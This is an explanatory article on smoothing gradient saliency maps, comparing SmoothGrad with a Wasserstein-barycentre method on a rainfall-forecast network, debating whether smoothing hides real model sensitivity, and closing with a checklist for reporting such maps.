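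Researchers added noise to the wind field and tracked the centre of mass of the gradient map. With noise below 40% of the value range, the forecast got less than 1% worse, but the centre moved by 10 to 15 km on average. The brightest point moved more, by up to about 32 km for one-hour forecasts and 115 km for five-hour forecasts. A jump of the brightest point alone doesn't prove that the pattern moved, because two distant peaks may just have swapped ranks. The researchers suspect that each hour of the forecast adds its own distortion.

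Suppose one noisy copy produces a bright line at column 10 and another produces the same line at column 14. SmoothGrad returns two lines at half brightness. WassersteinGrad returns one line at column 12, slightly blurred. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at each noisy copy, as in SmoothGrad.
2. Take absolute values and divide each map by its sum, so that it becomes a distribution of importance over the grid.
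3. Measure the distance between two distributions by the cheapest way of moving one onto the other, where the cost is the amount moved times the square of the distance it travels. This is the squared Wasserstein distance.
4. Find the distribution with the smallest total of squared distances to all the maps, called their barycentre. An added entropy term makes this fast enough for large grids, at the price of some blur.

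The barycentre has no signs, so a second version multiplies it by the vanilla gradient.

The researchers tested faithfulness with a variant of ROAD. For each percentage of pixels from 1% to 15%, they checked whether replacing the top pixels changed the forecast more than replacing random ones. The score is the fraction of these comparisons in which it did. The table gives results for forecasts five hours ahead, averaged over 100 rainy events, with standard errors.

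| Method | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.739 ± 0.018 |
| VarGrad | 0.740 ± 0.013 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.757 ± 0.017 |
| Barycentre | 0.762 ± 0.016 |
| Barycentre times gradient | 0.760 ± 0.017 |

The barycentre's lead over SmoothGrad is 0.005, well within the error bars, so these figures don't support the claim that the barycentre is more faithful. Its gain in stability is much larger. One hour ahead, small disturbances of the input changed the barycentre's pattern about 21 times less than SmoothGrad's. Some of that gain comes from blur. When the researchers strengthened the entropy term a hundredfold, the map became nearly six times more stable still, but also less concentrated. They didn't compare the barycentre with a blurred SmoothGrad map or a plain average of the absolute maps, so we can't tell how much the transport step contributes.

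With 20 noisy copies, a map took 14.6 seconds to compute on a laptop graphics card, compared with 7.4 seconds for SmoothGrad and 0.4 for the vanilla gradient. Computing the barycentre less exactly took 8.4 seconds, and the resulting maps did at least as well on faithfulness in a smaller test.

The barycentre makes sense only if the noisy maps are shifted copies of one pattern. In the example, no copy highlighted column 12. If the network sometimes relies on one weather front and sometimes on another, the barycentre may highlight the calm air between them, whereas SmoothGrad would correctly show both.

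### Removing noise or hiding behaviour

Supporters of smoothing argue that the variation it removes has no meaning, since an explanation shouldn't change with differences too small to see. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* even uses SmoothGrad maps as targets for training another network. It reports that SmoothGrad followed by a threshold removes noise and keeps the important parts, such as a bird's head and neck. But this claim relies on a visual judgement of which parts ought to be important.

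Bansal and colleagues take the opposite view, that cleaning up maps can mislead. They compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with vanilla gradients of the adversarially trained one. The two networks behave quite differently, with accuracies of 75.59% and 56.25%. In one example, the similarity between their maps rose from 0.52 without smoothing to 0.67 with 50 copies and 0.74 with 800, so a viewer might conclude that the networks work alike.

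The experiment's result may have less troubling explanations. Noise makes a map less similar to any other map, so removing it raises the similarity even if the underlying patterns were always alike. Adversarial training may also produce a network that resembles the smoothed version of the ordinary one. It would help to compare each smoothed map with the other network's map of a *different* photograph. If smoothing raises that similarity just as much, the maps have only become smoother.

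Still, the critics are right that smoothing can remove evidence of real behaviour. A tiny change to the input in the direction of the vanilla gradient can flip an ordinary network's prediction. This weakness matters greatly to anyone worried about attacks, and a smoothed map hides it. But the same sensitivity is a nuisance for someone who wants to know whether the prediction depends on the gazelle or the grass.

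So the dispute is largely about how big a change to the image the explanation should cover, and that can be tested. An experimenter can rescale the vanilla gradient and the smoothed map to the same length, add each to the image in growing steps, and record the class score. The vanilla gradient must raise the score more for very short steps, because it is by definition the direction of steepest increase. The smoothed map becomes the better guide at the step length where it starts to raise the score more. If that never happens, there is little reason to think the smoothed map describes this prediction.

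### A checklist for published maps

- **Settings.** The paper should state the noise level in the network's input units, the sample count, which output it differentiates, and whether it takes absolute values or squares before or after averaging. "SmoothGrad with default settings" is not enough.
- **Repeat runs.** Two maps from separate noise draws should agree, on the signed values and on the top pixels that the paper discusses.
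- **Random weights.** The map should change far more when the weights become random than it does between two runs on the trained network.
- **A faithfulness score with a baseline.** A deletion or ROAD score means little alone. The smoothed map should beat random pixels, an edge filter and a blurred vanilla gradient, by more than the variation between repeat runs.
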